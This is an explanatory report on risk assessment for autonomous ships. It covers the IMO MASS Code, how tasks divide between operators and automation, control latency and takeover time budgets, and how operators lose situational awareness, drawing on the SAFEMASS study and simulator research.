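# Situational awareness, mode confusion and trust on autonomous ships, and how hazard analysis finds these risks

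## Autonomous ships and the people who oversee them

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. This definition is from the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), published by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets safety rules for international shipping. An ore carrier whose crew leaves the bridge empty on the open ocean can be a MASS, and so can a vessel with nobody on board that people steer from an office. In both cases, software or people ashore do work that the crew on board would otherwise do. Better automation alone does not make a ship a MASS, so a conventional ship fitted with a newer autopilot is still conventional.

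The IMO calls a process autonomous when it can determine control actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". Outside those conditions, a person has to step in. In *MASS Momentum*, Michael Kei (2026) describes the industry's attention shifting from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones, which still rely on people on board or ashore. Kei is a vice president at ABS, a classification society (a body that checks ships against technical standards).

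A simple case shows what relying on people involves. A cargo ship is crossing open water at night with nobody at the wheel, while software holds the course and tracks the traffic. A smaller cargo vessel approaches from the port side. Under the international rules for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs), the smaller vessel must give way, and the larger one must at first keep its course and speed. The smaller vessel does not turn. As the two get closer, the software reaches the limit of what it can handle alone, and an alarm alerts a person. That person may be in a cabin two decks below the bridge, or in a control room hundreds of kilometres away with several other ships on the screens. Either way, the person has perhaps a few minutes to find out what is happening and what the ship is already doing about it, and to decide whether to take the controls.

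### The four degrees of autonomy

In 2018 IMO began reviewing its safety treaties to find out which provisions would block autonomous ships, which already fitted them and which needed amending. For this review, called the regulatory scoping exercise, it sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy. The table uses the wording in IMO's *Autonomous shipping* and, for the fourth degree, the short name in Baird Maritime's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee completes regulatory scoping exercise covering autonomous ships*.

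| Degree | Type of ship | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| One | Automated processes and decision support | Seafarers on board. Some operations may run unsupervised at times, with the crew ready to take control |
| Two | Remotely controlled, seafarers on board | People at another location. The seafarers on board can take control |
| Three | Remotely controlled, no seafarers on board | People at another location |
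| Four | Fully autonomous | The ship's own operating system |

According to PortNews, IMO did not intend the numbered degrees as a ranking and noted that a ship might operate at more than one of them during a single voyage. The degrees also have no legal force. The ship insurer West P&I, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, points out that IMO never meant them to classify conventional ships in service.

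In *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, Shahbakhsh (2026) goes further and argues that the labels now get in the way. On one ship the navigation may be autonomous, the engines remotely operated and the mooring still done by people on board, and the arrangement can change with traffic, weather or the quality of the data link. IMO built the adopted Code around functions and modes of operation, which allows for this variation, and may have done so for that reason. The objection is fair. The ship in this example fits degree one if its crew is on board and degree three or four if it is not, but the label does not show who will answer an alarm or how fast. The degrees remain useful mainly for reading older studies and rules, which rely on them heavily.

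### Why a person stays responsible

The human role is clear at the first three degrees of autonomy but less obvious at the fourth, when the ship is fully autonomous. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies of autonomous shipping and concluded that people ashore still help to monitor and control a fully autonomous ship, and remain the backup when the automation fails.

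Part of the reason is technical. IMO assumes that operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations, so it expects the crew or remote operators to be ready at all times to take over from the automation.

The other part is legal. Every MASS should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation in every mode of operation. The master may be ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. A voyage may have several masters in succession, but only one is responsible at any time. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by DNV, another classification society, makes clear that a master ashore must still be able to intervene.

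A person can be responsible for the ship in this sense without being able to act. In the night-time example, the master is responsible whether the alarm comes ten minutes or one minute before the vessels meet.

### Supervising and taking over

The operator is the person, on board or ashore, who answers the alarm, supervises the automation and may take over from it. An operator ashore works in a remote operations centre (ROC), a location away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions.

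An operator has two jobs that make different demands. Supervising means watching a system that mostly needs no help, while taking over means handling a ship, often at short notice and in a situation the automation could not handle. Zhang and colleagues call these remote supervision and remote control, and divide the work further into monitoring, supervision, intervention and direct control, which follow one another in a loop. They also distinguish between a backup operator, who follows the navigational information and judges whether to step in, and a passive operator, who stands by until the system signals that it needs help. In the example, the backup operator might have been watching the smaller vessel for a quarter of an hour before the alarm, while the passive operator would have no prior knowledge of the situation.

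Many of the problems arise when people switch from the first job to the second. The same review found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

Two settings recur in current plans. In one, a small crew sails with the ship but leaves the bridge unattended for part of the voyage. In June 2026 ABS, the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the navigation company Avikus agreed to study this arrangement for an ore carrier of 325,000 tonnes deadweight. According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), the bridge would be empty only under defined low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage. Polaris intends to use the ship's operating data to work out when the bridge should be attended and when it can be empty, taking the crew's response times into account, as The Maritime Executive's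 *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reported. The project is a concept study, and no ship sails this way under it yet. Avikus, which sells the navigation system, expects the unattended bridge to be the first kind of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the Code.

In the other setting, a ROC watches several ships at once. The appeal is largely economic, because qualified seafarers are scarce and this lets one crew cover more than one ship. *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, a July 2026 article by Krogness, describes how the research project SEAMLESS would arrange the work. In normal operation, the shore crew sees only the most critical information about each ship. When one ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew and the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships have problems at the same time, another remote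 crew takes over responsibility.

Operators face different difficulties on board and in a ROC. Someone called from a cabin has to reach the bridge and adjust to the dark, but can then look out of the window and feel the ship's motion. An operator in a ROC is already at the desk, but may have been attending to another ship and sees only what the sensors and the data link deliver. The reduced display lets the operator watch five ships, but leaves them knowing less about each one when called to intervene.

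### The rules and the ships in late 2026

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. The Code took effect on 1 July and is voluntary for now. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) gives the Code's scope as cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of enclosed volume) or more. IMO also invites governments to apply the Code to smaller autonomous ships as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger ships, warships or high-speed cargo craft.

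The Code is goal-based. It specifies the result a ship and its operators must achieve, broadly the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, but not how to achieve it. This gives designers freedom, but it also shifts work onto the people who must show that a new arrangement is safe enough and those who must judge whether it is.

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) gives the timetable for making the Code mandatory. The committee's December 2026 session is to set up a working group on an experience-building phase, in which governments and companies gather data from using the voluntary Code. Work on a mandatory version follows in 2028, with adoption expected by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. DNV describes the 2032 date as the earliest possible and notes that the committee accepted it might have to revisit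 the schedule. IMO can also adopt the mandatory Code before the experience-building phase is complete, so it may do so without some of the data meant to inform the rules.

Practice so far is modest in scale. The autonomous ships now in service are mostly remotely controlled, and they work in national and coastal waters, on inland waterways and in the offshore sector, according to the shipowners' association BIMCO in *Autonomous Ships*. Three operations from 2026 give an idea of the staffing:

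- *Marit*, an all-electric vessel built to cross the Oslofjord in Norway without a crew, still had two people on board in July while awaiting final approval. They can take control if necessary.
- *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre vessel for mapping and inspecting the seabed, has nobody on board, and operators control it from shore. Krogness puts the reduction in crew at 75 per cent, so a good part of the work has presumably moved ashore with the controls.
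- Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, runs several uncrewed vessels at once on coastal surveillance in the Middle East. A small team in an onshore control centre monitors them and intervenes when required. This is the company's own account, by its executive Haagensen (2026), in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*.

None of these is a large cargo ship on an international voyage, the kind the Code mainly addresses. *Reach Remote 1* is far below the tonnage threshold, and *Marit* stays within one fjord. Experience from them is valuable, but it comes from short routes and small vessels, so analysts should be cautious about applying it to an ore carrier in mid-ocean. Growth may also be gradual. Panos Stavrakakis, co-chair of a specialist group on autonomous ships at a professional institute for marine engineers, said in IMarEST's *MASS Code* that "momentum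 will be slow".

### Hazards, safeguards and the order of the analysis

An owner who wants approval for such a ship must first assess the risks. In this assessment, a hazard is a situation that could threaten human life, health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. This is the usual meaning in safety engineering; IMO defines "intolerable risk" in the Code but not risk itself. A safeguard, which the Code calls "mitigation", is a measure that keeps a hazard from ending in a loss.

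In the night-time example, the hazard is a vessel that fails to give way while nobody is on the bridge. The risk depends on how often that happens, how often it leads to a collision, and how much loss of life, damage and pollution the collision would cause. The safeguards include the alarm, an automatic fallback such as slowing down, and the operator.

An analysis that counts the operator as a safeguard must also consider how the operator can fail. An operator who has lost situational awareness does not know what is around the ship, what it means or what will happen next. In mode confusion, the operator is mistaken about which mode the system is in, and may wait for an avoiding turn that the autopilot is not set to make. An operator who trusts the automation more than its reliability justifies may step in too late, while one who trusts it too little may override a sound manoeuvre.

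Analysts mainly use two methods to find where such failures could lead to an accident. Hazard identification (HAZID) is a structured workshop in which experts list what can go wrong, why, and with what result. Fault tree analysis (FTA) starts from one accident, such as a collision, and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it.

The whole analysis runs in this order:

1. Describe the operation, including who does what and where the limits of the automation lie.
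2. Study the three human failures and the conditions that bring them on.
3. Hold the hazard identification workshop.
4. Build a fault tree for the accident of most concern.
5. Estimate how likely the operator is to fail when called.
6. Check for hazards that the workshop and the fault tree missed.
7. Choose safeguards and test whether they work.

If the assumptions, systems or equipment behind an assessment change after approval in a way that alters the operation, IMO expects the owner to repeat the affected part of the assessment. IMO gives the example of a ROC that is approved to control one ship and whose owner then adds a second.

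## Describing the operation before looking for hazards

The analysis starts with a written description of the operation, which IMO calls the Concept of Operations (ConOps). IMO expects it to be the basis for the assessment at every step of approval. It should show, for any moment of the voyage, what the automation is doing, what the operator is doing, and how long the operator would need to take over. Without these details, the experts in a hazard workshop have to fill them in themselves, and they will not all do so in the same way.

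The description stays in use after approval. The record that accompanies the ship's safety certificate includes a summary of which tasks are assigned to people and which to systems, and the owner should keep the ConOps up to date as the ship or the ROC changes.

### SAFEMASS and its ships

The worked example from here on is SAFEMASS, a two-part study that the classification society DNV GL (now DNV) carried out for the European Maritime Safety Agency between June 2019 and March 2020. The agency wanted to know what new risks and regulatory gaps autonomous ships would bring, so that it could inform EU governments, the European Commission and possibly IMO. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS*, Part 1 (Øie, Norstein and colleagues, 2020), covers ships with a small crew and a bridge that is often empty. Part 2 (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020) covers ships with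 nobody on board and operators in a ROC.

These ships are all hypothetical. The teams described them in enough detail to run workshops and build fault trees, but had too little data to quantify the risks. The study also predates the MASS Code by six years. It is useful here as an example of method, and in places it shows what a description can leave out.

| Concept ship | Route and distance | People | Bridge attended |
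|---|---|---|---|
| Car and passenger ferry (Part 1) | Halhjem–Sandvikvåg, Norway, 12 nautical miles | Four on board | About 50 minutes of each hour |
| Container feeder (Part 1) | Bremerhaven–Kristiansand, 300 nautical miles | Four on board | 1 hour of 42 |
| Bulk carrier (Part 1) | Milne Inlet, Canada–Rotterdam, 3,600 nautical miles | Four on board | 2 hours of 290 |
| Three identical small container ships (Part 2) | Gothenburg–Frederikshavn, 50 nautical miles | None on board; one bridge operator and one engine operator ashore | Never; the operators work from a ROC |

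The bulk carrier is the extreme case, because it requires somebody on the bridge for only 2 hours of its 290-hour turnaround, or about 1 per cent. Those 2 hours are spent manoeuvring in port, and the rest consists of 240 hours at sea and 48 hours in port. The crew consists of two bridge operators and two engine operators, who also cook, clean and look after the machinery. At sea, the person on watch carries a portable alarm that gives basic information about a problem, but the details are available only on the bridge.

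In Part 2, one bridge operator and one engine operator watch all three ships, and two more people are needed to cover 24 hours. A large screen shows the essentials for the whole fleet, and the operators have to look for anything further. The Part 1 team also assumed that their ships could detect when they had reached their limits and would then call for help. But the Part 2 ships cannot always do this, and if they miss a problem they carry on until an operator interrupts. The Part 2 operators therefore have to catch failures that trigger no alarm. IMO now expects an autonomous system to be able to detect whether it is still working within its design limits, so the Part 2 ships, as described, would probably have trouble gaining approval under the Code.

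The nearest current counterpart to the bulk carrier is Polaris's ore carrier, the subject of the "conditional unmanned bridge" study that ABS (2026) and its partners announced in June. Both ships carry a crew and make long ocean passages, but the ore carrier is more than four times the size. According to MarineLink, Polaris derives the numerical limits, Avikus defines the operational concept and technical requirements, the shipyard works out the design changes, and ABS reviews the result independently. Avikus already has a navigation support system that DNV has type-approved and that, as The Maritime Executive reported, HD Hyundai fits as standard on new ships.

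The two concepts differ in when the bridge can be empty. On the SAFEMASS bulk carrier, it is empty for the whole sea passage, whatever the conditions. The 2026 partners would allow an empty bridge only in certain low-risk conditions, so the crew could leave and return several times during one crossing. This is more cautious, but it requires somebody to define "low-risk" with numerical limits for traffic, weather and visibility, which the announcement does not yet include.

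### Dividing each function between people and automation

A description such as "the ship navigates itself" is too general to analyse, so the SAFEMASS teams broke each ship's work down into a tree of functions. The functions below each one in the tree show how the ship achieves it, and the function above shows why it is needed. Navigation during transit, for example, breaks down into keeping to the track, monitoring the surroundings, evaluating them, avoiding collision and grounding, choosing a route for the weather, communicating, and reacting to distress signals. The teams then selected functions for closer study that could contribute to an accident and that automation would change most.

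The next step is to split each function into four parts:

- **Detection** is acquiring the information, from sensors or by eye.
- **Analysis** is interpreting it, for instance recognising a light as a fishing vessel and predicting where it will go.
- **Planning** is deciding what to change, such as the course or speed.
- **Action** is making the change through the rudder and engines.

IMO's 2026 Code defines a "control action" by the same four parts, with slightly different names, so an analyst who uses this split is already following the Code's definition.

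The description states who performs each part of the operation in each operating mode. The table shows this for collision avoidance, using three situations that Øie and colleagues discuss in Part 2.

| Part of the function | Normal transit | The automation cannot interpret the traffic | Port manoeuvring, where the automation's analysis is known to be weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automation | Automation | Automation |
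| Analysis | Automation | Operator | Operator |
| Planning | Automation | Automation, once the operator has switched it back on | Operator |
| Action | Automation | Automation | Automation |
| Operator's other work | Supervises three ships | Supervises the other two as far as possible | Supervises the other two as far as possible |

Designers plan for the operator's part in port manoeuvring, so they can provide displays and training for it. When the automation fails to interpret the traffic in mid-transit, the operator has to take over the same job without warning. Øie and colleagues argue for deciding as much as possible in advance how to divide the work between operator and automation, so that operators do not have to troubleshoot whatever the designers left unsolved.

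The table omits the interval between the alarm and the moment somebody takes over. This interval matters in the night-time crossing, which closely follows a SAFEMASS scenario. On the Part 1 ships, the automation is steering during this time. It keeps making decisions and acting on them whether or not anyone answers the alarm, and either resolves the situation or puts the ship into a fallback. An operator who arrives on the bridge four minutes after the alarm may find the ship on a different heading than when it sounded. The description should therefore include this interval as a separate mode.

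The description should also list the information each operator task requires. To judge how urgent the crossing is, the operator must know which system needs help, how critical the alarm is, how close the two vessels will pass, and how soon. To take control, the operator also needs a log of what the automation has already done. If that log is available only on the bridge, the operator cannot start to understand the situation until they arrive there.

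### Operational boundaries and minimum risk conditions

An operational boundary is the condition at which the ship leaves normal automated operation and needs help or a fallback. In Part 1, Øie and colleagues distinguish two sources of such conditions. Part of the ship, such as the propulsion or a sensor, may fail or degrade, or a situation outside, such as traffic for which the software finds no solution, may exceed what the ship was built to handle.

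Beyond the boundary lies the minimum risk condition (MRC), the safest state the ship can reach when it cannot continue normally. Examples from the study include:

- sailing to a safe place with reduced capability;
- moving as slowly as possible;
- stopping and holding position;
- going to the next waypoint and stopping there;
- dropping an emergency anchor;
- beaching the ship under control.

Most of these are active states that still require working machinery. Which one is safest depends on where the ship is and what is happening around it. In mid-Atlantic, the water is too deep to anchor. In the night-time crossing, slowing down may let the smaller vessel pass ahead, but it also makes the rudder less effective.

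For this reason, the designers should rank the MRCs, with a clear path from each one to the next if it fails or is out of reach. The ship should normally be able to sustain the last-resort MRC indefinitely. In congested waters, it should always have at least two MRCs available. Ordinary breakdowns should not trigger an MRC. Under the guideline that DNV GL applied in the study, the ship should handle failures expected more than once a year through redundancy, such as a second steering system.

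IMO uses other terms for much the same structure. The Operational Envelope describes what the ship as a whole can and cannot do, and each automated system has its own Operational Design Domain, the range of conditions in which it works as intended. A ship that leaves its envelope should enter a predefined "fallback state", which corresponds to the MRC. If one system leaves its domain while the ship as a whole remains inside its envelope, as might happen when one of two radars fails, the ship is only in a "degraded state". Under the Code, a ship that is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state is in an "unsafe state", which this structure is meant to prevent.

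### Operator presence and control latency

Control latency is the time from the call for help until the operator has effective control. It depends first on where the operator is and what they were doing when the call came. Both SAFEMASS teams sorted this into four classes they adapted from a draft international standard on MASS terminology.

| Part 1: operator on board | Part 2: operator in a ROC | Control latency |
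|---|---|---|
| 0, none: nobody is available to take the controls | RM0: nobody monitors the ship or can take control | No takeover is possible |
| 1, backup: available, but not on the bridge | RM1: available in the control room, but perhaps not at the control station | Longer: the operator may have to reach the controls and then understand the situation |
| 2, available: on the bridge, but not controlling the ship | RM2: at or near the station, monitoring with short interruptions | Short: mainly the time needed to understand the situation |
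| 3, in control: at the controls and steering | RM3: monitoring and controlling continuously | Zero or close to it |

The two scales match only roughly. A backup operator on a bulk carrier may be several decks down in a cargo space, while an RM1 operator is no farther away than across the room. A class 2 operator is on the bridge but may not have been watching the traffic, whereas an RM2 operator has been watching most of the time.

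A class applies to one ship at one moment. On the bulk carrier, the bridge operator is in class 3 or 2 while leaving port and in class 1 for the next ten days. In the ROC, an operator who takes manual control of one ship is at RM3 for that ship, and Øie and colleagues warn that the other two may then be partly or wholly unsupervised. A single class for the operator in the ConOps would hide these differences. The classes also rank latencies without giving their length, so an analyst has to find out whether "longer" means, say, three minutes or fifteen.

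### A time budget

A time budget compares the time the operator needs with the time the situation allows. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from SAFEMASS or any real ship.

Suppose that in the night-time crossing the alarm sounds when the vessels are 6 nautical miles apart, and that they are closing at 24 knots. They would meet in 15 minutes. The operator does not have all of that time, because a large ship needs room to turn. If the last effective manoeuvre must begin at 2 miles, 10 minutes remain. The general rule is:

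*time available = (distance at the alarm − distance at the last effective manoeuvre) ÷ closing speed*

| Minutes | Operator 4 minutes away, alarm at 6 miles | Operator 8 minutes away, alarm at 6 miles | Operator 8 minutes away, alarm at 8 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Noticing the alarm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Walking to the bridge | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Understanding the situation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
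| Acting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Needed in total | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| Margin | 1 | −3 | 2 |

The arrangement only just works when the operator is four minutes away. If the operator is eight minutes away, perhaps in the engine room, the avoiding turn comes three minutes too late even though nobody has made a mistake. Moving the alarm out to 8 miles restores a two-minute margin.

At 24 knots, each extra minute of latency uses up 0.4 miles. Closing speed matters just as much. Two ships meeting head-on at 15 knots each close at 30 knots. This cuts the time available from 10 minutes to 8, which makes even the nearer operator a minute late. Setting the alarm by time to closest approach instead of distance would remove much of this effect.

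Earlier alarms cause more unnecessary trips to the bridge, because at 8 miles many vessels that will eventually give way have not yet done so. An operator who repeatedly makes the trip for nothing may stop hurrying. An alternative is to keep the operator closer to the bridge, or to vary the warning time with the operator's distance from it, which is one of the Part 1 team's recommendations.

In a ROC, the operator has almost no distance to walk, but may first have to leave another ship in a safe condition and may take longer to understand the situation without a view from the window. The response time is still the sum of the times for each step. In either setting, the time needed to understand the situation is the hardest to estimate, because it varies with the person and the traffic. An average would be misleading, since an operator who needs three minutes on average will often need more.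 Polaris's plan to derive response times from real crew operations could give better figures than an analyst's guess, provided the data include slow responses as well as typical ones.

### Why whole-ship autonomy levels are too coarse

SAFEMASS began with autonomy levels. It used a scheme that Australia, Denmark, Finland, France and Turkey had proposed to IMO, and this scheme differs from IMO's own four degrees of autonomy. The number after A gives the level of autonomy, and the number after B shows whether qualified operators are on board. The Part 1 ships were A3-B1 and the Part 2 ships were A2-B0.

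Part 1 describes an attempt to apply one level to all of a ship's functions, in all modes and scenarios, and concludes that this was "neither useful nor practical". Its comparison of A2 with A3 shows why. At both levels the ship acts without asking permission. At A2 the operator is always informed of the system's decisions and can override it at any stage. At A3, supposedly the more advanced level, the operator is informed only in an emergency or outside set limits, and can override the system only outside those limits. As defined, the two levels differ mainly in that the A3 operator is told less and has less power to intervene. It is not clear from the definitions that the A3 system is any more capable.

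The teams had to add their own assumptions to make the levels usable. The Part 2 team read "always informed" as meaning that the operator always has access to the information, since nobody can follow every decision on three ships at once. They also assumed that an A2 ship is worse than an A3 ship at recognising its own limits. This is sensible, but another team could have made different assumptions and analysed a different ship under the same label.

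Øie and colleagues therefore recommend deciding on automation separately for each function. At a minimum, the description should define who is responsible for detection, analysis, planning and action, the operator's role, and whether the operator is present and available. Shahbakhsh's objection to IMO's degrees of autonomy, made six years later, is essentially the same.

A complete map takes a lot of work because it covers every function in every mode, including failures. Øie and colleagues concede that this may look excessive, but reply that automation will arrive gradually, one system at a time. That answer is reasonable for a conventional ship that gains an automated lookout, but less convincing for a ship designed from the start to sail without a crew, where most functions change at once and the full map is probably unavoidable.

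Autonomy levels still have some use at the very beginning, for quickly establishing whether anyone is on board and whether the system needs permission to act. They also helped to divide SAFEMASS into two studies with different questions. An analyst can use a level as the title of a description, but cannot derive an alarm time or an operator's task from it.

### How a poor description reveals itself

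The clearest sign is a boundary with no measurable parameter, such as "Sudden increase in wind and waves" in the Part 1 hazard log. No sensor can raise an alarm on "sudden", and two captains might disagree about whether it had happened. In the same entry, the ship has to change course, slow down or seek shelter, but the operator's options are to continue ahead or go around. Elsewhere, the log gives the fallback as "MRC to be defined".

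Øie and colleagues acknowledge that exact parameters were not always possible in a concept study. The loose wording may have been adequate for finding hazards in a workshop, but approval requires more precision. In the study's summary volume, Øie (2020) lists missing or wrongly defined boundaries and MRCs among the main risks, because the system then raises the alarm too late or not at all.

A usable weather boundary, with invented numbers, might be a mean wind above 20 metres per second for ten minutes or a significant wave height (the average height of the highest third of the waves) above 5 metres. Once either limit is exceeded, the ship alerts the operator, and if nobody responds within five minutes, it slows down and turns towards the weather. Each part can be tested and each number challenged. SAFEMASS comes close to this in one scenario, in which a bulk carrier with a flooding hold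 slows down, turns towards the weather and asks the operator to take control.

Other gaps appear only when the analyst compares one part of the description with another. The SAFEMASS bulk carrier has somebody on the bridge for two hours per turnaround, during port manoeuvring. However, its route runs through the English Channel, where SAFEMASS expects heavy traffic, and SAFEMASS suggests elsewhere that the operator should be on or near the bridge in such waters. At the ship's speed of 15 knots, two hours cover 30 nautical miles, far less than the length of the Channel. Either the bridge is attended for much longer than the operating profile allows, or the ship passes through some of the busiest water in the world with nobody on the bridge. The control latency is quite different in the two cases, so the analyst has to ask the owner which one is meant.

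## Loss of situational awareness

The time budget allowed three minutes for understanding the situation, but an operator can use all three and still misunderstand it. In 1995 the human factors researcher Mica Endsley divided situational awareness (SA) into three levels: perceiving what is around the ship, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Many maritime studies still use this model. Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues place SA before decision and performance in *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*. An operator who misunderstands the traffic therefore tends to give the wrong rudder order, even if they steer well.

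### The three levels in a collision encounter

In the night-time crossing, a failure of perception (level 1) means that the operator does not notice the smaller vessel, perhaps because its radar echo is weak or because the screen is showing another ship's surroundings. In a failure of comprehension (level 2), the operator sees the vessel but does not realise that it may collide with the ship. Its compass bearing, the direction in which it lies from the ship, has hardly changed for five minutes. Under the COLREGs, this is a sign of a possible collision, but an operator who has just arrived sees the vessel's light without knowing that its bearing has stayed steady.

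Projection (level 3) can fail even when the operator has perceived and understood everything correctly. In an example with invented figures, the ship is making 15 knots and is 2 nautical miles from the point where the two tracks cross. It will get there in 8 minutes and the smaller vessel in 12, so the ship should pass 4 minutes ahead. But the automation has begun to slow the ship. At an average of 10 knots, the ship will also take 12 minutes, and the two vessels will arrive together. An operator who worked from the speed at the time of the alarm would judge the encounter safe.

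Projections also go out of date. In *遠隔操船における複数隻監視の基礎的研究* (roughly, "basic research on monitoring several vessels in remote ship handling"), 前畑, 鈴木 and colleagues (2026) ran simulator trials in which participants monitored one vessel or several. They concluded that safe collision avoidance depends on both the first judgement and reassessing it as the situation changes. For example, an operator may reasonably decide at 6 miles that a smaller vessel will give way, switch to monitoring another ship, and not notice when this stops being true.

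### Out of the loop until the call

Human factors researchers call people "out of the loop" when they no longer take part in control and have stopped following what the system is doing. An operator called from a cabin is out of the loop and has to build all three levels of awareness while the ship keeps moving.

A similar problem arises on conventional ships, where the officer on watch sometimes has to call the master to the bridge urgently. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a natural stand-in for a takeover from automation because, from the master's point of view, the ship has been running by itself. Of the 47 masters surveyed, 38 had been called to the bridge in an emergency, on average about 11 times in their careers.

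| Type of call | Average time to reach the bridge and gain SA | Average time the situation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Routine calls in general | 6.1 minutes | Not asked |
| Emergency calls in general | 2.9 minutes | Not asked |
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful emergency call | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

Some masters gave longer times than the average, up to 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 minutes for a routine call. Nine masters said they could manage an emergency in 5 minutes. A container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in that time. Experience made practically no difference to the times masters gave.

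These figures rely on the memories of a small group of volunteers, so they may leave out the calls that went badly. They are probably also too favourable to a MASS, because a master who reaches the bridge gets a briefing from an officer who has been watching the traffic, while the operator of a ship with an empty bridge has only alarms and automatic messages. For the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 masters rated the briefing as effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and automatic messages.

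### One operator, several ships

In a ROC, the operator may be out of the loop on one ship because they are working on another. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, considers it likely that one operator will oversee several ships on long ocean passages. MUNIN, an earlier European research project on unmanned ships, designed its shore centre around the hypothesis that one operator could monitor and control six ships at once. According to MUNIN's *Final Report Shore Control Centre*, tests of the centre were mostly successful. Working practice has so far reached three ships. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that the Norwegian company Massterly has, for the first time, supervised that many at once (*Yara Birkeland*, *Marit* and *Therese*). That trial shows the arrangement can work,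 but it provides little evidence of what happens when two of the three ships need help at the same time.

The most direct test of the number of ships comes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, had 32 people supervise simulated ferries from a control centre on land. Each participant dealt with two events. In the first, a "handover", the automation detected the problem and passed control to the participant. In the second, a "takeover", the participant had to notice the problem and step in unprompted. The team varied five conditions:

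| Condition | Settings compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Video gamers or ship navigators | Neither group did better overall |
| Passive monitoring before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with only minor effects on performance |
| Number of vessels | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time available to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with less time |
| Decision support system | Present or absent | Worse without it |

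Five conditions with two settings each make 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants. If each person had a different combination, every row of the table compares two groups of 16, which is respectable for a simulator study. Only eight people would have had both three vessels and 20 seconds, so the experiment is weaker evidence on how the difficulties combine. More ships and less time probably make things worse in open-sea encounters too, but the time windows there are much longer, so an analyst cannot assume the effect is the same size.

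The number of ships may be too simple a measure of an operator's workload. Murai (2026), in *Multi-vessel Monitoring*, replayed data from real voyages to an experienced captain, who monitored four vessels at once while wearing an eye tracker and a heart sensor. Where the captain looked depended on how congested the waters were, but mental workload stayed stable. Murai adds that the operator needs experience of the ship and the sea area. Four ships in open water may therefore be easier to monitor than two in a busy strait. The stable workload offers limited reassurance, because the captain was watching a replay and could not change the outcome.

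### Missing cues and late data

A person on the bridge feels the ship slow down before reading it on an instrument. A change in vibration may be the first sign of trouble with the propeller, and the crew can hear from the rudder machinery that the ship has begun to turn. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis on remotely operated ships, points out that such noises can be critical for diagnosing a fault and that a remote operator cannot hear them. The operator depends on sensors instead and has to allow for one of them being wrong.

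Lynch interviewed seven operators of autonomous vessels and four other experts, and used a systematic method to predict errors in a control centre. Lynch also analysed the crash of WK050, an uncrewed aircraft supervised from a ground control station. Lynch compared what the operators did with what the design required of them, and concluded that awareness, clear roles, training and display design all mattered. This work identifies plausible problems in some detail but does not measure how often they occur or how long a takeover takes.

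Small simulator studies have produced similar findings. In *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, six participants supervised simulated unmanned cargo vessels using equipment adapted from a ship's bridge. The results suggest that human problems, notably the limits of the operator's perception, can remain even when designers build a system from components they assume to be reliable. Kawashima and colleagues found that their remote station provided no view astern and spread the information over three screens. They also thought the joystick was hard to use with so little physical feedback.

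The data link can also delay what the operator sees, and Lynch warns that this may leave less time for safety-critical decisions. A delayed picture is harmful because it still looks normal. At 15 knots, a ship moves about 230 metres in 30 seconds, so an operator with a 30-second delay is steering from a position the ship has already left. Delays that differ between instruments are even harder to handle. If the radar data are 2 seconds old and the camera picture is 10 seconds old, the same vessel appears in two places, and the operator has to work out that there is only one. Murai lists combining instruments with different delays among the skills that remote operators need.

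### Skills that fade

Automation also takes away the practice that keeps an operator competent. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) starts from an irony that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: as automation increases, operators need more training for the rare occasions when they have to intervene. The machine now does the routine work that used to provide this training, which leaves operators with mostly the difficult cases. On the SAFEMASS bulk carrier, two bridge operators share about two hours of manoeuvring every twelve days. Fading skill affects awareness as well as steering, because an operator who has forgotten how slowly the ship turns will project its path wrongly.

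Researchers disagree about how much seagoing experience remote operators need. In *Monitoring of One Vessel*, Kato (2026) had 16 mariners, from third officers to captains, work in pairs in a simulated ROC, with one monitoring the ship and the other deciding on evasive action. Kato concluded that both roles require experience at sea, partly because it helps the decision-maker compensate for the limits of remote awareness. In the NTNU experiment, however, navigators did no better than gamers.

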